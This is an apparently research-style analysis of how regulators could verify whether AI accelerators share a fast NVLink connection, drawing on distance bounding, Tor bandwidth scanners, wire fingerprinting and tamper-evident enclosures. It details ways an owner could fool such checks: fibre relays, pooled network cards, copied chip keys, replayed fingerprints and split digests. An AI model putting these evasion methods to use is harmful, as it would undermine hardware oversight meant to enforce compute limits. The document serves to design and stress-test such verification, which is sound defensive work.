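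The owner could also use buffers to make a slow connection look fast. A device beside A could accept 18 GB at full speed and send it slowly to a device beside B, which would then deliver it to B at full speed. If A reported only its sending speed and B reported only its receiving speed, both would truthfully report 1.5 TB/s. A therefore has to time the whole exchange, from sending the first byte to receiving the digest. A must also keep any data it prepares in advance in protected memory, because if the owner's software could read the data a second early, the network would have plenty of time to deliver it.

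### A digest that helpers cannot share

If the owner controls B's firmware or key, B may not need the data at all. Ten ordinary servers beside A could each receive a tenth of the stream and calculate part of the digest. They would then send their small results to B, which would combine and sign them. This attack is possible for accelerators because the digest, a Merkle tree, splits into parts. Sheng and colleagues chose it for that property, so that each server can check its own packets.

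The usual remedy is a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Ivanov and colleagues use a "strongly ordered function", whose result almost certainly changes if the order of operations changes. A single chain of such steps would be far too slow for 18 GB, because a GPU gets its speed from doing many operations at once. The digest could instead use thousands of parallel chains. Each chain would read from anywhere in the 18 GB, with each result determining where it reads next. The starting points would depend on a random number that A sends after the last byte, so nobody could calculate the digest as the data passed through and discard the data along the way.

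A read from an A100's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, or less than half a microsecond, so a chain of 2,000 consecutive reads would take under 1 ms. Ten servers that each held a tenth of the data would have to fetch nine out of ten values from one another. Even at 5.9 µs per fetch, the fastest typical InfiniBand round trip that Baydamirli and colleagues measured, each chain would take more than 10 ms. The servers would miss the 20 ms deadline even if they had received the data at NVLink's peak speed.

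*TrustCheckpoints* (2025) uses a similar idea to find malware on small devices. The method scans a device's fast memory several times in random order, so malware that hides by moving data to slower storage causes a measurable delay.

An ordered digest does not stop a single device from impersonating B if the device can receive and store the whole stream. Another GPU beside A could do this.

### Faster helpers in timed attestation

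In timed attestation, a device proves which code it is running by finishing a calculation on time. The main threat is that a helper could answer for the device. *VIPER*, by Li and colleagues, calls this a proxy attack. In its scheme, a computer's CPU asks a peripheral, such as a network adapter, for a checksum of the peripheral's code. Malware on the peripheral would need extra time to fake the checksum, and the delay would expose it. But the malware could also forward the request to a faster machine.

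Li and colleagues assume that this machine can calculate the answer instantly. The extra delay is then

T_send + T_receive − T_compute

where the first two terms are the times to send the question to the helper and get the answer back, and the third is the time that an honest peripheral needs for the calculation. The attack is detectable only if the result is large enough to measure. Over the adapter's 1-gigabit Ethernet port, a round trip of two minimum-size packets takes 1,152 nanoseconds, so each calculation has to take less time than that. *VIPER* also makes the helper send more data. The checksum has 26 parts, and the CPU waits until the last moment to choose which one it wants, so the helper has to return all the parts that might be needed.

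The sketched throughput test would increase T_send instead. The CPU would send the peripheral a large amount of random data to include in the checksum, and malware would have to forward all of it. The CPU could lengthen the resulting delay as much as necessary by sending more data. The adapter's connection to the CPU could carry up to 8.5 gigabits per second, compared with 1 gigabit per second over Ethernet. NVLink is faster than a Rubin GPU's networking by a similar ratio.

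*SAGE* applies timed attestation to GPUs and runs the timer in a protected program on the same machine's CPU. In the main experiment, an A100 took an average of 0.4941 seconds to run the checksum loop 100,000 times. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one instruction that did nothing, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, so the test could detect a single added instruction.

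It would have been much worse at detecting a remote helper, because the limit is 2.3 ms above the average and forwarding the question to an identical GPU in the next rack would add only microseconds. Ivanov and colleagues recommend a shorter calculation, so that the margin is smaller than the network delay. To guard against helpers inside the same machine, both systems check the fastest device first and keep it busy until they have checked the slower ones.

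In a bandwidth challenge, a helper's position matters more than its computing speed, because a fast machine in another building still has to receive the data. A GPU beside A is therefore a greater danger than a distant machine. It cannot decrypt the stream or authenticate the digest if B is genuine and B's keys never leave its port, but if the owner has copied B's key, it can do both and pass the test in B's place.

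### Pooled network cards

The deadline calculation assumed that a cheating pair has only its own network connections. In a 72-GPU rack, the owner can also use those of other GPUs, because NVLink connects every GPU to all the others at full speed. Suppose that B is in another rack. The owner could alter how the NVLink switches route packets so that they divide A's stream among A's neighbours. These would send their shares through their own network cards to B's neighbours, which would pass them to B over NVLink. The owner would need the network cards of only four GPUs at each end to reach 0.9 TB/s and meet the 20 ms deadline, and those of seven to match NVLink's full speed. The protocol of Sheng and colleagues does not face this problem, because in their model data from honest servers can reach the access point only through the connection being measured.

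Testing many pairs at once makes pooling much harder. Suppose an owner claims to have 72 GPUs in one rack, but 36 are in one room and 36 in another. The verifier gives each GPU a random partner at the last moment and tests all 36 pairs together. On average, about 18 pairs will have one GPU in each room. At 0.9 TB/s each, those pairs need 16.2 TB/s in each direction, but the networking of 36 GPUs carries only 8.1 TB/s, so about half of them will miss the deadline. With a looser deadline of 30 ms, the 18 pairs would need 10.8 TB/s, and the owner could pass by adding only a third more network capacity.

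A single misplaced GPU could still escape detection, because only its stream has to leave the rack and the other 71 GPUs' network cards, idle during the test, could help carry it. The verifier could respond as *SAGE* and *VIPER* do, by keeping potential helpers busy. While the NVLink test runs, each GPU would also send a timed stream through its own network card to a GPU in another declared rack, leaving the cards no spare capacity. This wouldn't stop an owner who has installed extra network cards in secret or built equipment that connects directly to the NVLink ports.

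### Relays as fast as the link

A relay that carries NVLink's full bandwidth over optical fibre passes this test even if A and B are in different cities. Every byte arrives slightly later than over a short cable, but the data rate is the same. The 20 ms deadline leaves 3 ms to spare, which would allow for about 300 kilometres of fibre each way. No choice of data or digest prevents this, because the relay delivers everything that A sends. A pass shows only that the two ends can exchange data at 0.9 TB/s or more, which many kinds of wiring could provide.

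Adding a latency bound limits how far apart the chips can be, to about 180 metres of fibre each way with the earlier 4 µs packet test, or about a metre with a fast reply circuit in the port. The table assumes that the chips have such a circuit and that the owner has not copied their keys.

| How A and B communicate | Latency test | Bandwidth test |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine scale-up link | Pass | Pass |
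| A short cable for the timed bits, network cards for everything else | Pass | Fail |
| A full-speed fibre relay to another building | Fail | Pass |
| A full-speed relay over a very short distance | Pass | Pass |

If the two tests ran separately, an owner could use a short cable for the latency test and then switch to a long, fast relay for the bandwidth test. The chips could prevent this by combining the tests. At unpredictable moments during the 18 GB transfer, A's port would pause data on one lane at a time and run a few timed rounds there, until it had tested every lane. A and B would derive the schedule from a secret they share, so the owner would not know when to switch. In a rack with NVLink switches, each GPU would run the timed rounds with its switch while the rest of the data continued to the other GPU.

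To pass the combined test, a relay would have to carry the full traffic of every lane and add only a few nanoseconds of delay. A set of analogue amplifiers in a short cable might manage this.

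## What does Tor's experience teach about measuring bandwidth?

Tor is a network that hides which websites a person visits. *TorMult* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2023) puts its users at about two million a day. Volunteers run its several thousand servers, called relays, and a user's software sends data through a chain of three of them, called a circuit. The operator of the first relay can see who the user is, and the operator of the last can see which website they want, but neither can see both. Someone who runs both relays can match the traffic at the two ends and identify the user. The software picks relays at random, with probability roughly proportional to their bandwidth, so an operator who makes a relay look ten times faster than it is will receive about ten times as much traffic. Researchers have studied this form of cheating since at least 2007, and their results are relevant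 to any bandwidth test between accelerators.

### Relays that reported their own speed

In Tor's early years, each relay announced its own bandwidth and nobody checked. Users' software chose each relay with a probability roughly proportional to its announced bandwidth. *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor* (Bauer, McCoy and colleagues, 2007) exploited this in a private copy of the network by adding 6 malicious relays to 60 honest ones. A malicious relay could claim a very fast connection while running on a home cable modem, because it needed only enough bandwidth to accept new users. The six relays compromised over 46% of the circuits that new users tried to build. If the software had given every relay the same chance, they would have held both ends of about 0.7% of circuits (6/66 × 5/65).

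### TorFlow's recognisable probes

Tor's first bandwidth scanner, TorFlow, dates from 2011, according to the Tor Project's *How Bandwidth Scanners Monitor The Tor Network*. Trusted servers called bandwidth authorities used it to build circuits of two relays and time the download of files between 16 kilobytes and 64 megabytes. Traudt, Jansen and Johnson (2020), in *FlashFlow*, explain how TorFlow turned the results into a weight for each relay:

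weight = reported bandwidth × (measured speed / average measured speed of all relays)

A relay that doubled its claimed bandwidth still doubled its weight, whatever the download showed.

Relays could also recognise the test, because TorFlow's circuits had two relays instead of the usual three and the bandwidth authorities' addresses were public. A malicious relay could drop its users' traffic when a test began and devote its whole connection to the download. Traudt and colleagues cite demonstrated attacks on TorFlow that raised a relay's weight by factors of 89 and 177.

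Tor relays' self-reported bandwidth was inaccurate even when nobody lied. Each relay reported the highest rate it had sustained for ten seconds in the past five days, so a relay with few users reported less than it could carry. When Traudt and colleagues flooded 4,867 relays with traffic for 20 seconds each, the estimate of Tor's total capacity rose by about half.

Relays could still detect a test disguised as an ordinary three-relay circuit. Sendner and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise such tests from packet headers and arrival times, without reading the contents. A second classifier combined the network's outputs for five packets at a time. Together they scored above 99% on a standard measure that penalises both missed tests and false alarms, and took less than half a millisecond. A test contains thousands of packets, so a relay could wait for five of them before dropping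 its users' traffic and lose almost nothing.

### EigenSpeed and PeerFlow

Two other designs use no special test traffic. In EigenSpeed, each relay records the speed of its ordinary connections with every other relay and reports the list to Tor's central authorities. The authorities combine the lists into a matrix and compute its eigenvector, which gives each relay a weight. A relay's weight is high if other highly weighted relays report fast connections with it. The calculation starts from a group of trusted relays.

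Traudt and colleagues summarise several ways liars can exploit this. An unevaluated relay receives an average weight, so an attacker can gain influence by adding many new relays. An attacker with 2% of the network can make up to 20% of the honest relays look malicious, and the system then removes them. Relays that lie for one another can raise their combined weight by a factor of 7 to 28, depending on how many relays are trusted.

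In PeerFlow, relays report how many bytes they have exchanged with one another. If trusted relays hold a share τ of the total weight, an attacker can inflate its weight by a factor of at most 2/τ, which is 10 when 20% of the weight is trusted. With no trusted relays, an attacker who starts with more than about 4% of the total weight can eventually gain as much as it likes.

### FlashFlow's saturation test

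FlashFlow makes no attempt to disguise its test. It works as follows:

1. A coordinator chooses a secret, random time for each relay in every 24-hour period.
2. When the time comes, a team of measurers sends the relay random data for 30 seconds, faster than the relay is likely to be able to handle.
3. The relay decrypts the data and sends it back, and the measurers check a random sample of it.
4. The relay continues to serve its users but limits their traffic to a fixed share of the total, and reports how much it carried each second.
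5. For each second, the coordinator adds the returned data to the reported user traffic, ignoring any amount above the limit.
6. It takes the median of the 30 totals as the relay's capacity.

If the result comes too close to the limit of what the measurers could send, the coordinator repeats the test with a larger allocation.

The main way a relay tested alone can inflate its result is by lying about its user traffic. Suppose its true capacity is C and the share of traffic allowed for users is r. A malicious relay can stop serving users, use all of C for the test and claim the maximum user traffic, which gives it a score of C/(1 − r). Traudt and colleagues recommend r = 25%, which limits the gain to a factor of 1.33. *FlashFlow*, a proposal to Tor's developers by Traudt, Johnson and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a relay with a capacity of 100 megabits per second that claims another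 33 in user traffic and receives credit for 133. A smaller r would reduce the gain but slow down more users during tests.

The sample also has to be large enough to catch forgeries. The original paper suggests checking about one data cell in 100,000. In 30 seconds, a relay at 10 megabits per second handles about 73,000 cells, so it could forge every one and still escape detection almost half the time. The proposal considers checking one cell in 125 instead. The same relay would then have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, even if it forged only one cell in 125.

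In trials over the internet, FlashFlow measured a relay's capacity to within 11% in 95% of cases. Traudt and colleagues also simulated three measurers, each with 1 gigabit per second, surveying the whole Tor network as it was in July 2019. The survey took 599 slots of 30 seconds, or just under five hours, on the median day and 5.1 hours on the slowest. The comparison below comes from the same paper, and two of its authors also worked on PeerFlow.

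| System | Source of the measurement | Largest gain from cheating | Time to cover the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorFlow | Self-reports and test downloads | 177 times | 2 days |
| EigenSpeed, 20% of relays trusted | Other relays' reports of speed | 21.5 times | 1 day |
| PeerFlow, 20% of weight trusted | Other relays' reports of bytes exchanged | 10 times | Over 14 days |
| FlashFlow | Saturation by a team of measurers | 1.33 times | 5 hours |

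### Relays that share a machine

FlashFlow's limit of 1.33 does not hold when an operator runs several relays on one machine. If the coordinator tests the relays at different times, each can use the machine's full bandwidth during its own test and receive credit for all of it.

Sendner and colleagues demonstrated this attack on sbws, TorFlow's successor, with five relays on one virtual machine in a private network. To estimate the effect of larger groups, they used three months of Tor's records to calculate how often two tests would overlap and force the relays to share bandwidth. Ten relays on one machine would receive 9.9 times the credit they deserved, and 120 relays would receive 92.5 times. They calculated that ten servers with 109 relays each and a combined bandwidth of 8 gigabits per second could attract half of Tor's traffic, even though the rest of the network advertised 678 gigabits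 per second.

Traudt and colleagues acknowledge that FlashFlow has this weakness. They suggest testing relays together if they have the same operator or are otherwise suspected of sharing a machine, and the proposal would also test together relays with the same or neighbouring internet addresses. But an operator can rent scattered addresses and not declare that it runs all the relays. Sendner and colleagues add that a FlashFlow relay may refuse a test, which would help an operator keep the tests apart.

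### What Tor runs today

Tor has not adopted FlashFlow, and the proposal still has the status "Draft". Tor's bandwidth authorities use Simple Bandwidth Scanner (sbws), which the Tor Project began developing in 2018. Sbws adjusts the size of its downloads so that each takes 5 to 10 seconds, but it still builds two-relay circuits and scales the results by TorFlow's method. It is still maintained, and Debian's *sbws* page lists version 2.2.0 among its current packages. Voting data from 2 December 2026, shown on nothingtohide.nl's *View Relay "artikel5ev4"*, include seven bandwidth authorities. The Tor Project's *onbasca* announcement introduced a successor in 2022, but onbasca's documentation describes the same two-relay circuits and scaling. The features that made TorFlow easy to cheat are therefore still in use.

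### Measurers that collude

FlashFlow relies on most of its measurement teams being honest. Proof of Backhaul, Sheng and colleagues' test for wireless access points, includes a proof of how many dishonest measurers it can tolerate. The protocol scales down the measured speed in case some measurers help the access point cheat. Others may work for a competitor and try to make the connection look slow by withholding data or reporting a false time.

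Sheng and colleagues guard against both kinds of false result by choosing the n measurers at random from a larger pool. If up to f of them may be dishonest, the access point has to collect only as much data as the other n − f would send. The verifier likewise waits for n − f reports of how long the test took and uses the median. Up to f of these reports may be false, so the at least n − 2f honest reports are certain to outnumber them only if n − 2f is greater than f, which means fewer than a third of the measurers may be dishonest. Each measurer also signs its packets, so if it denies that its data arrived, the access point can produce them as proof.

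This protection lowers the speed credited to honest access points. When 2 of 10 measurers withheld their data from a 250 Mbit/s connection, the test measured 241 Mbit/s, but the scaling reduced the guaranteed figure to 181. With 3 dishonest measurers out of 10, the most the proof allows, an honest connection would be credited with four-sevenths of its speed. A verifier with a reliable timer can wait for every honest report and tolerate up to half the measurers being dishonest, but with 4 dishonest measurers out of 10, an honest connection would be credited with only a third of its speed.

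### Lessons for accelerators

A chip's own report of its link speed should not count towards the result. TorFlow measured relays but multiplied each measurement by a number that the relay supplied, so a relay could still inflate its result by lying. FlashFlow uses earlier estimates only to decide how much data to send. A verifier could likewise use a chip's reported speed only to set the size of the transfer, then pass or fail the chip based on the measured time.

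Filling the link is safer than disguising the test, because an owner who recognises a full-speed test still has to carry the data. A disguise may fail even if the traffic is encrypted, because the classifier that Sendner and colleagues built needed only packet headers and timing, and encryption does not hide timing from equipment on a cable. The test schedule should still be secret, as in FlashFlow, because an owner with a day's notice could connect extra equipment and use it to help one rack after another.

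The *TorMult* results show that chips that might share capacity need to be tested at the same moment. This would limit the pooling of network cards and help to expose copied keys. Suppose genuine chips test an altered GPU that holds the keys of two chips, B and C. In separate tests, the GPU could pass as either. If both tests ran together, it would have to receive two 18-gigabyte streams, which would take 24 milliseconds at NVLink's peak speed on a Rubin GPU and miss the 20-millisecond deadline. The chips also should not control when the test takes place.

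A verifier should cap how much anyone can gain by falsifying a number it cannot check. Suppose a regulator let training continue on a quarter of the link during a test and accepted the chips' reports of that traffic. Altered chips could then make a link of 0.675 terabytes per second (TB/s) appear to run at 0.9 TB/s by overstating their training traffic. If 0.9 TB/s were the pass mark, an owner who pooled network cards to reach it would need the cards of three GPUs at each end instead of four. The regulator can avoid this problem by pausing all other work during the test.

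Ten GPUs in a rack could use Sheng and colleagues' method to measure another GPU, but the method's assumption that at most three in ten measurers are dishonest is easier to justify when different people run the measurers. All the GPUs in a rack belong to the owner under test, and one firmware flaw could compromise them all. The assumption would be more reasonable if the owner had to open each chip separately to extract its key.

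### Where the comparison breaks down

Attackers can flood EigenSpeed with new relays because anyone can set up a Tor relay and give it a new identity. An owner of accelerators cannot create new identities this way, because the manufacturer certifies each chip's key.

Tor's tests also cross the public internet, where other traffic and distance affect the result, and they must estimate an unknown capacity. A scale-up link is short, carries no outside traffic and has a published top speed. The verifier only needs to learn whether the link's speed exceeds a threshold set at several times the speed of the alternative, so an 11% error would matter much less.

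Tor relays and AI accelerators differ most in who can measure them. FlashFlow uses outside measurers with enough bandwidth to exceed any relay's capacity. They need 2.84 times the capacity of the fastest relay, which meant a total of about 3 gigabits per second in 2019. The same margin for one direction of NVLink on a Rubin GPU would require about 34,000 gigabits per second, and the port isn't connected to the internet. The chips therefore have to measure each other, as relays do in EigenSpeed and PeerFlow, the two designs whose results depend on how many participants are trusted. Attestation can justify trusting the chips only while their keys and firmware remain intact.

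Tor operators who cheat want their relays to look fast, whereas an owner subject to a limit on linked chips would want a fast link to look slow or absent.

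## Can the physical path itself be recognised?

A short, fast relay might pass both a timing test and a bandwidth test, but the owner has to change the wiring to install it. Every cable and circuit-board trace has small irregularities that affect its signals, and a chip can measure them. If the measurements match an earlier record, or "fingerprint", the path is probably the same one as before. The fingerprint cannot show that the path was a direct link, so someone has to confirm this when the chip first records the fingerprint, a step called enrolment.

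### How a wire reflects a pulse

The impedance of a wire is the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it. It depends on the wire's shape and on the insulation around it. Where the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, part of the signal bounces back. The reflected fraction is

Γ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

Time-domain reflectometry sends a pulse down a wire and records the reflections. The time each reflection takes to return gives the distance to its source, as in distance bounding. A change in impedance from 50 to 55 ohms reflects about 5% of the signal, and an unconnected end reflects all of it.

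*A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2021) describes a reflectometer built from the ordinary input and output pins of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. In a test on a 193 cm HDMI cable, the reflectometer detected the connector, the far end of the cable and two deliberate bends, with a resolution of about 5 cm.

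Chip A could use this method to measure the length of its own cable without any reply from chip B, so a copied key or altered firmware in B would not affect the result. However, the measured length is only as accurate as the assumed signal speed. The reflections from the two ends of the HDMI cable arrived 19.46 nanoseconds (ns) apart, which gives a length of 180 cm at the speed Xu and colleagues used, 13 cm too short. The method also measures only as far as the first device on the cable, so a relay at the end of a 2-metre cable would give the same length as a genuine chip there.

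### Fingerprints of circuit-board traces

DIVOT, an earlier system by the same research group, uses reflections to authenticate the connection between a processor and its memory. *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*, by Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, describes how it is designed to work while the connection is in use. It measures the reflections that ordinary data produces as the voltage rises or falls, so it doesn't need to send special pulses.

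These reflections can be weaker than the electrical noise. DIVOT therefore repeatedly checks whether the voltage is above a reference level, which needs only a simple circuit. Noise makes the result vary, but the share of checks above the level reveals the voltage. DIVOT shifts the moment of measurement in steps of 11 picoseconds (ps) to build a profile of the trace with a resolution of 0.8 millimetres. Both chips store this profile at enrolment and compare later measurements with it.

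In tests on six 25-centimetre traces on one circuit board, the equal error rate was below 0.06%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine traces as often as it accepts wrong ones. The rate rose to 0.14% when the temperature varied between 23 and 75°C, and to 0.27% when the board vibrated.

DIVOT also detected three kinds of tampering. Replacing the receiving chip with another of the same model caused a large change at the end of the trace. Soldering on a wire changed the profile, and removing the wire did not restore it. A magnetic probe held near the trace had a smaller effect, but DIVOT could still detect and locate the probe. Each check took at most 50 microseconds.

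A 72-GPU Rubin rack has up to 2,592 NVLink connections, 36 for each GPU. With an error rate of 0.06% per connection, checking the whole rack would produce one or two false alarms, and at 0.27% it would produce seven. Xu and colleagues expect accuracy to improve exponentially if a system monitors several wires at once, but they had not tested this. The prototype ran at 156 megahertz, about 700 times slower than the symbol rate of a 224-gigabit-per-second lane.

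Research on vehicles suggests some limits. *CAN Radar* (2019), which looks for extra devices on the networks inside cars, warns that reflections can fade before they return. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) uses the shape of electrical signals to identify devices in aircraft. Adding a receiver did not change the signal significantly, but replacing a receiver and changing the line was detectable. A device that only listens may therefore escape notice. The main threat to proving adjacency is a relay, which has to interrupt the line and so should cause a larger change.

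### What a port measures during link training

High-speed ports already collect some information about their wiring. A cable badly distorts a fast signal, so two ports "train" their link before using it. They adjust filters in the transmitter and receiver to cancel the distortion (equalisation). A receiver with several lanes also compensates for small differences in delay between the lanes.

NVLink's training procedure is not public, but PCIe's gives an idea of the data available. According to Teledyne LeCroy's *Debugging PCIe Dynamic Link Behaviors*, a PCIe device can request one of 11 preset transmitter settings or choose finer adjustments. Links repeat equalisation as they move up to higher speeds, and fifth-generation PCIe links perform it three times (Texas Instruments, 2022). Once a link is working, software can read how far the receiver could shift its sampling point in time or voltage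 before errors became a problem. All ports running at 16 gigatransfers per second or faster must support this, according to the manual for Debian's pcilmr tool.

Raytheon's patent application *Detection System and Method* (Jennings, Hoffman and Craig, 2017) proposes using such data as a fingerprint. It combines filter settings with an "eye diagram", which overlays many received bits to show how much room for error the receiver has. One version counts errors at 256 voltage settings and 4,096 time settings on each of eight PCIe lanes. It keeps records covering periods from one second to 194 days to distinguish gradual wear from a sudden change.

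A patent application describes a method but does not show that it works in practice. Cables of the same design may produce very similar settings. A choice among 11 presets gives at most 3.5 bits of information per lane. Presets might distinguish a short board trace from a long cable, but they are unlikely to distinguish two cables of the same model. The finer filter settings, error margins and lane delays are more promising.

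Lane delays can be very distinctive inside a chip package. In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb measured the delays of 288 wires between two of the silicon dies in an FPGA. The receiving die shifted its clock in steps of 14 ps to find when each signal arrived. To cancel changes that affected all the wires, they grouped the wires into 144 pairs and recorded the difference in delay within each pair.

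Deric and Holcomb tested 20 FPGAs of the same model, 100 times each. Summed across all 144 pairs, two measurements of the same FPGA differed by 68 ps on average and at most 124 ps. Measurements of different FPGAs differed by 848 ps on average and at least 686 ps. They estimate an error rate of about 2 in 10²⁴, but extrapolated this from only 20 devices. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) is a patent on the same idea. Nobody appears to have shown that NVLink cables differ as clearly.

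To use link-training data as evidence, a port could pass its settings, margins and delays to the chip's security module, which would sign them together with the verifier's random number. The random number would prove that the signature is new, but the measurement could still be old. *SerDes Link Training*, an Intel patent application (Das Sharma, 2021), describes saving the settings from one training session and reusing them in the next. This saves time, but the port could then report settings from a cable that the owner has since replaced. The verifier would therefore have to require a full retraining, controlled by hardware or attested firmware.

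### Recognising a GPU by its memory latency

Latency can also serve as a fingerprint. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) present a test that customers can use to check that a provider has rented them the right GPU. It runs as an ordinary program, without special access or a manufacturer's key. They tried it on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200 and three Blackwell models (the RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 and B200).

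A GPU contains many small processors (streaming multiprocessors, or SMs), which lie at different distances from each part of the memory system. The program uses one SM at a time and times a chain of memory reads, each of which must finish before the next can start. Repeating this for every SM and a range of memory locations produces a table of latencies. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the latencies typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average.

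Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000. They rescaled each SM's latencies so that only the pattern mattered, and a classifier matched each SM with the most similar one among the rest. It assigned all 358 SMs to the correct GPU. But the test covered only two GPUs, and they were different products with 170 and 188 SMs, so counting the SMs would also have told them apart. A verifier would need to distinguish GPUs of the same model, because all the GPUs in a rack are normally the same model. For that harder comparison, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

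A second version of the test bypasses the cache, a small fast memory, and groups SMs according to which memory regions they reach fastest.

| GPU | Groups of SMs | Extra latency between groups |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | One | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles (15.5 ns) |

The B200 consists of two dies joined by a very fast link, and crossing that link adds 30 cycles, or 15.5 ns, to a read. A signal takes the same time to travel along about 1.5 metres of cable and back. An ordinary program can therefore detect a delay as small as that of a short cable by averaging many reads.

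The size of the delay is not enough to identify its cause. The H200 has almost the same penalty, yet its two groups of SMs are on a single die with a divided cache. Alpay and Alpay could interpret the results because they already knew how each GPU was built. They describe the B200's penalty as 342 times the normal variation, but they measured that variation on the RTX 5090, with a different kind of read. They also rented the B200 too briefly to calculate a confidence interval.

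All of these measurements took place inside individual GPU packages. Shen and colleagues measured 792 ns for a single write over NVLink, so a difference of 15.5 ns would be only 2% of the total. Recognising an NVLink path this way would require evidence that its latency is stable under load and differs from that of neighbouring links.

The program condenses its results into a certificate containing hashes of the data, code and settings, which a verifier can check without a GPU. The hashes can reveal later changes to the data, but they do not prove that a GPU produced it. Alpay and Alpay argue that a stand-in GPU could not reproduce the original's latencies, but an owner who has run the test once could write a program that outputs the recorded table with a little noise added. The two authors accept that the method suits cooperative hosts and that attestation with manufacturers' keys is stronger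 where available.

The certificate also includes a location estimate based on internet delays. For the B200, the estimate was within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. This could help show which country a GPU is in, but not whether it shares a rack with another GPU.

### Drift, repairs and imitation

A verifier has to tolerate some change in a fingerprint, because temperature and age affect wires. When Deric and Holcomb heated an FPGA by about 25°C, the average delay rose by 3.7%, and some wires were twice as sensitive as others. Without correction, the heated FPGA began to look like a different device. They solved this by measuring how each wire's delay changes relative to the average, which requires no thermometer. Their ageing test found no effect but lasted only hours, whereas a data centre may use its cables for years.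 Allowing for more drift reduces false alarms but also lets less accurate imitations pass.

Repairs are a greater practical difficulty. Because DIVOT can detect a replacement chip of the same model, a legitimate repair looks like an attack. If the connections in a Rubin rack are divided evenly among its nine switch trays, replacing one tray would invalidate 288 fingerprints. The chips could enrol new fingerprints automatically, but they would then also accept a relay that the owner installed under the pretence of a repair.

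An inspector could attend each repair, or the chips could repeat the timing and bandwidth tests before accepting new fingerprints. The fingerprints would then be useful mainly between those tests. DIVOT doesn't interrupt normal traffic, so it could detect changes continuously, while a bandwidth test has to pause training.

An owner can also study a path for as long as they like. Xu and colleagues argue that stored fingerprints need not be secret, because nobody can make a second wire with the same irregularities. Deric and Holcomb point out that an attacker who replaces a die would have to match its delays to within picoseconds without seeing the receiver's measurements. These are good defences against a thief or a dishonest supplier, but an owner can unplug a cable, measure it in a laboratory and try to build a relay that plays back the expected reflections. The relay would need extremely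 fast analogue circuits, and its reflections would have to change with temperature as the cable's do.

An owner who controls chip A's firmware could more easily record the correct fingerprint and make A report it indefinitely. A fresh challenge would not expose this, because honest measurements of the wire would also be nearly the same every time.

Retimers limit how much of the path a fingerprint covers. *4.3 Retimers*, an online copy of a section of the PCIe standard, explains that a retimer carries out equalisation separately in each direction. Chip A's settings therefore describe only the stretch of cable up to the retimer. Adding a retimer after enrolment should change the fingerprint. But if one was there from the start, the owner could replace the cable beyond it with a much longer one without changing A's fingerprint, although a timing test might reveal the added length. NVLink switches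 have the same effect. The verifier would need a signed fingerprint for every stretch of cable between A and B.

### Sealing the path in an enclosure

A verifier can seal the path in an enclosure so that nobody can change it unnoticed, instead of trying to recognise it. Petrie and Aarne suggest several enclosures for accelerators, ranging in size from a single chip to a whole data centre. To protect a link, the enclosure has to contain both chips and everything between them, which in a 72-GPU system means the rack. An inspector would check the wiring before closing the enclosure.

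A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also reacts, for instance by erasing keys or destroying the chips. The first kind is usually enough for evidence of adjacency. One design has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls and sensors that monitor the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the wall.

Another design uses the mesh's electrical properties to generate the key that signs attestation reports. Damaging the mesh destroys the key, so the chips can no longer produce valid reports. This works without a battery, but deriving the key may take seconds. An attacker might act faster, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors that respond within milliseconds.

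Cooling is difficult because a B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat. If the barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger, air-cooled enclosure needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could pass heat to a second loop outside.

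Maintenance may cost more, since technicians could no longer replace trays without breaking the seal. If each GPU had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 52% chance of at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. If the owner needed only 68 of the 72, GPU failures would force the owner to open the rack early less than once in 1,000 rack-years, though switches, pumps and power supplies can fail too. Spares are easier to use in a rack where every GPU connects to central switches than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

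Petrie and Aarne believe that governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. They are somewhat reassured that it would be difficult to tamper secretly with a large share of the accelerators in a data centre. But a government might only have to open one or two racks to fake a link between two particular chips.

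## Can chips prove that they have no other fast link?

Timing tests, bandwidth tests and fingerprints can help prove that a fast link exists, but they do little to prove that one doesn't. Two chips can demonstrate a fast link by using it, but slow replies don't show that they lack one, because their owner could have slowed or disconnected it for the test.

### Why a slow result proves nothing

The argument applies to any test that relies on replies and their timing:

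1. With only a slow connection, two chips can produce a certain set of results, N.
2. With a fast link, they can produce a larger set, F. It contains everything in N, because the owner can always add delay, send less data or use the slow connection instead.
3. A result proves that a fast link exists if it is in F but not in N. A transfer at NVLink's full speed is an example.
4. A result would prove that no fast link exists only if it were in N but not in F. No such result is possible.

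Distance bounding cannot show that two chips have no fast link. The Brands–Chaum and Hancke–Kuhn protocols set an upper limit on the distance between the chips, and a late reply only loosens that limit. If a microsecond of chip B's reply time is unexplained, B is at most 100 metres of cable away and could be only 2 metres away. A bandwidth challenge sets a lower limit on speed, so a link measured at 0.2 TB/s could be capable of 1.5 TB/s. The broadband test by Sheng and colleagues and Tor's FlashFlow proposal have the same limitation, and adding measurers or hiding the schedule does not remove it. A fingerprint can reveal changes to a known wire, but it cannot detect a second cable that nobody enrolled.

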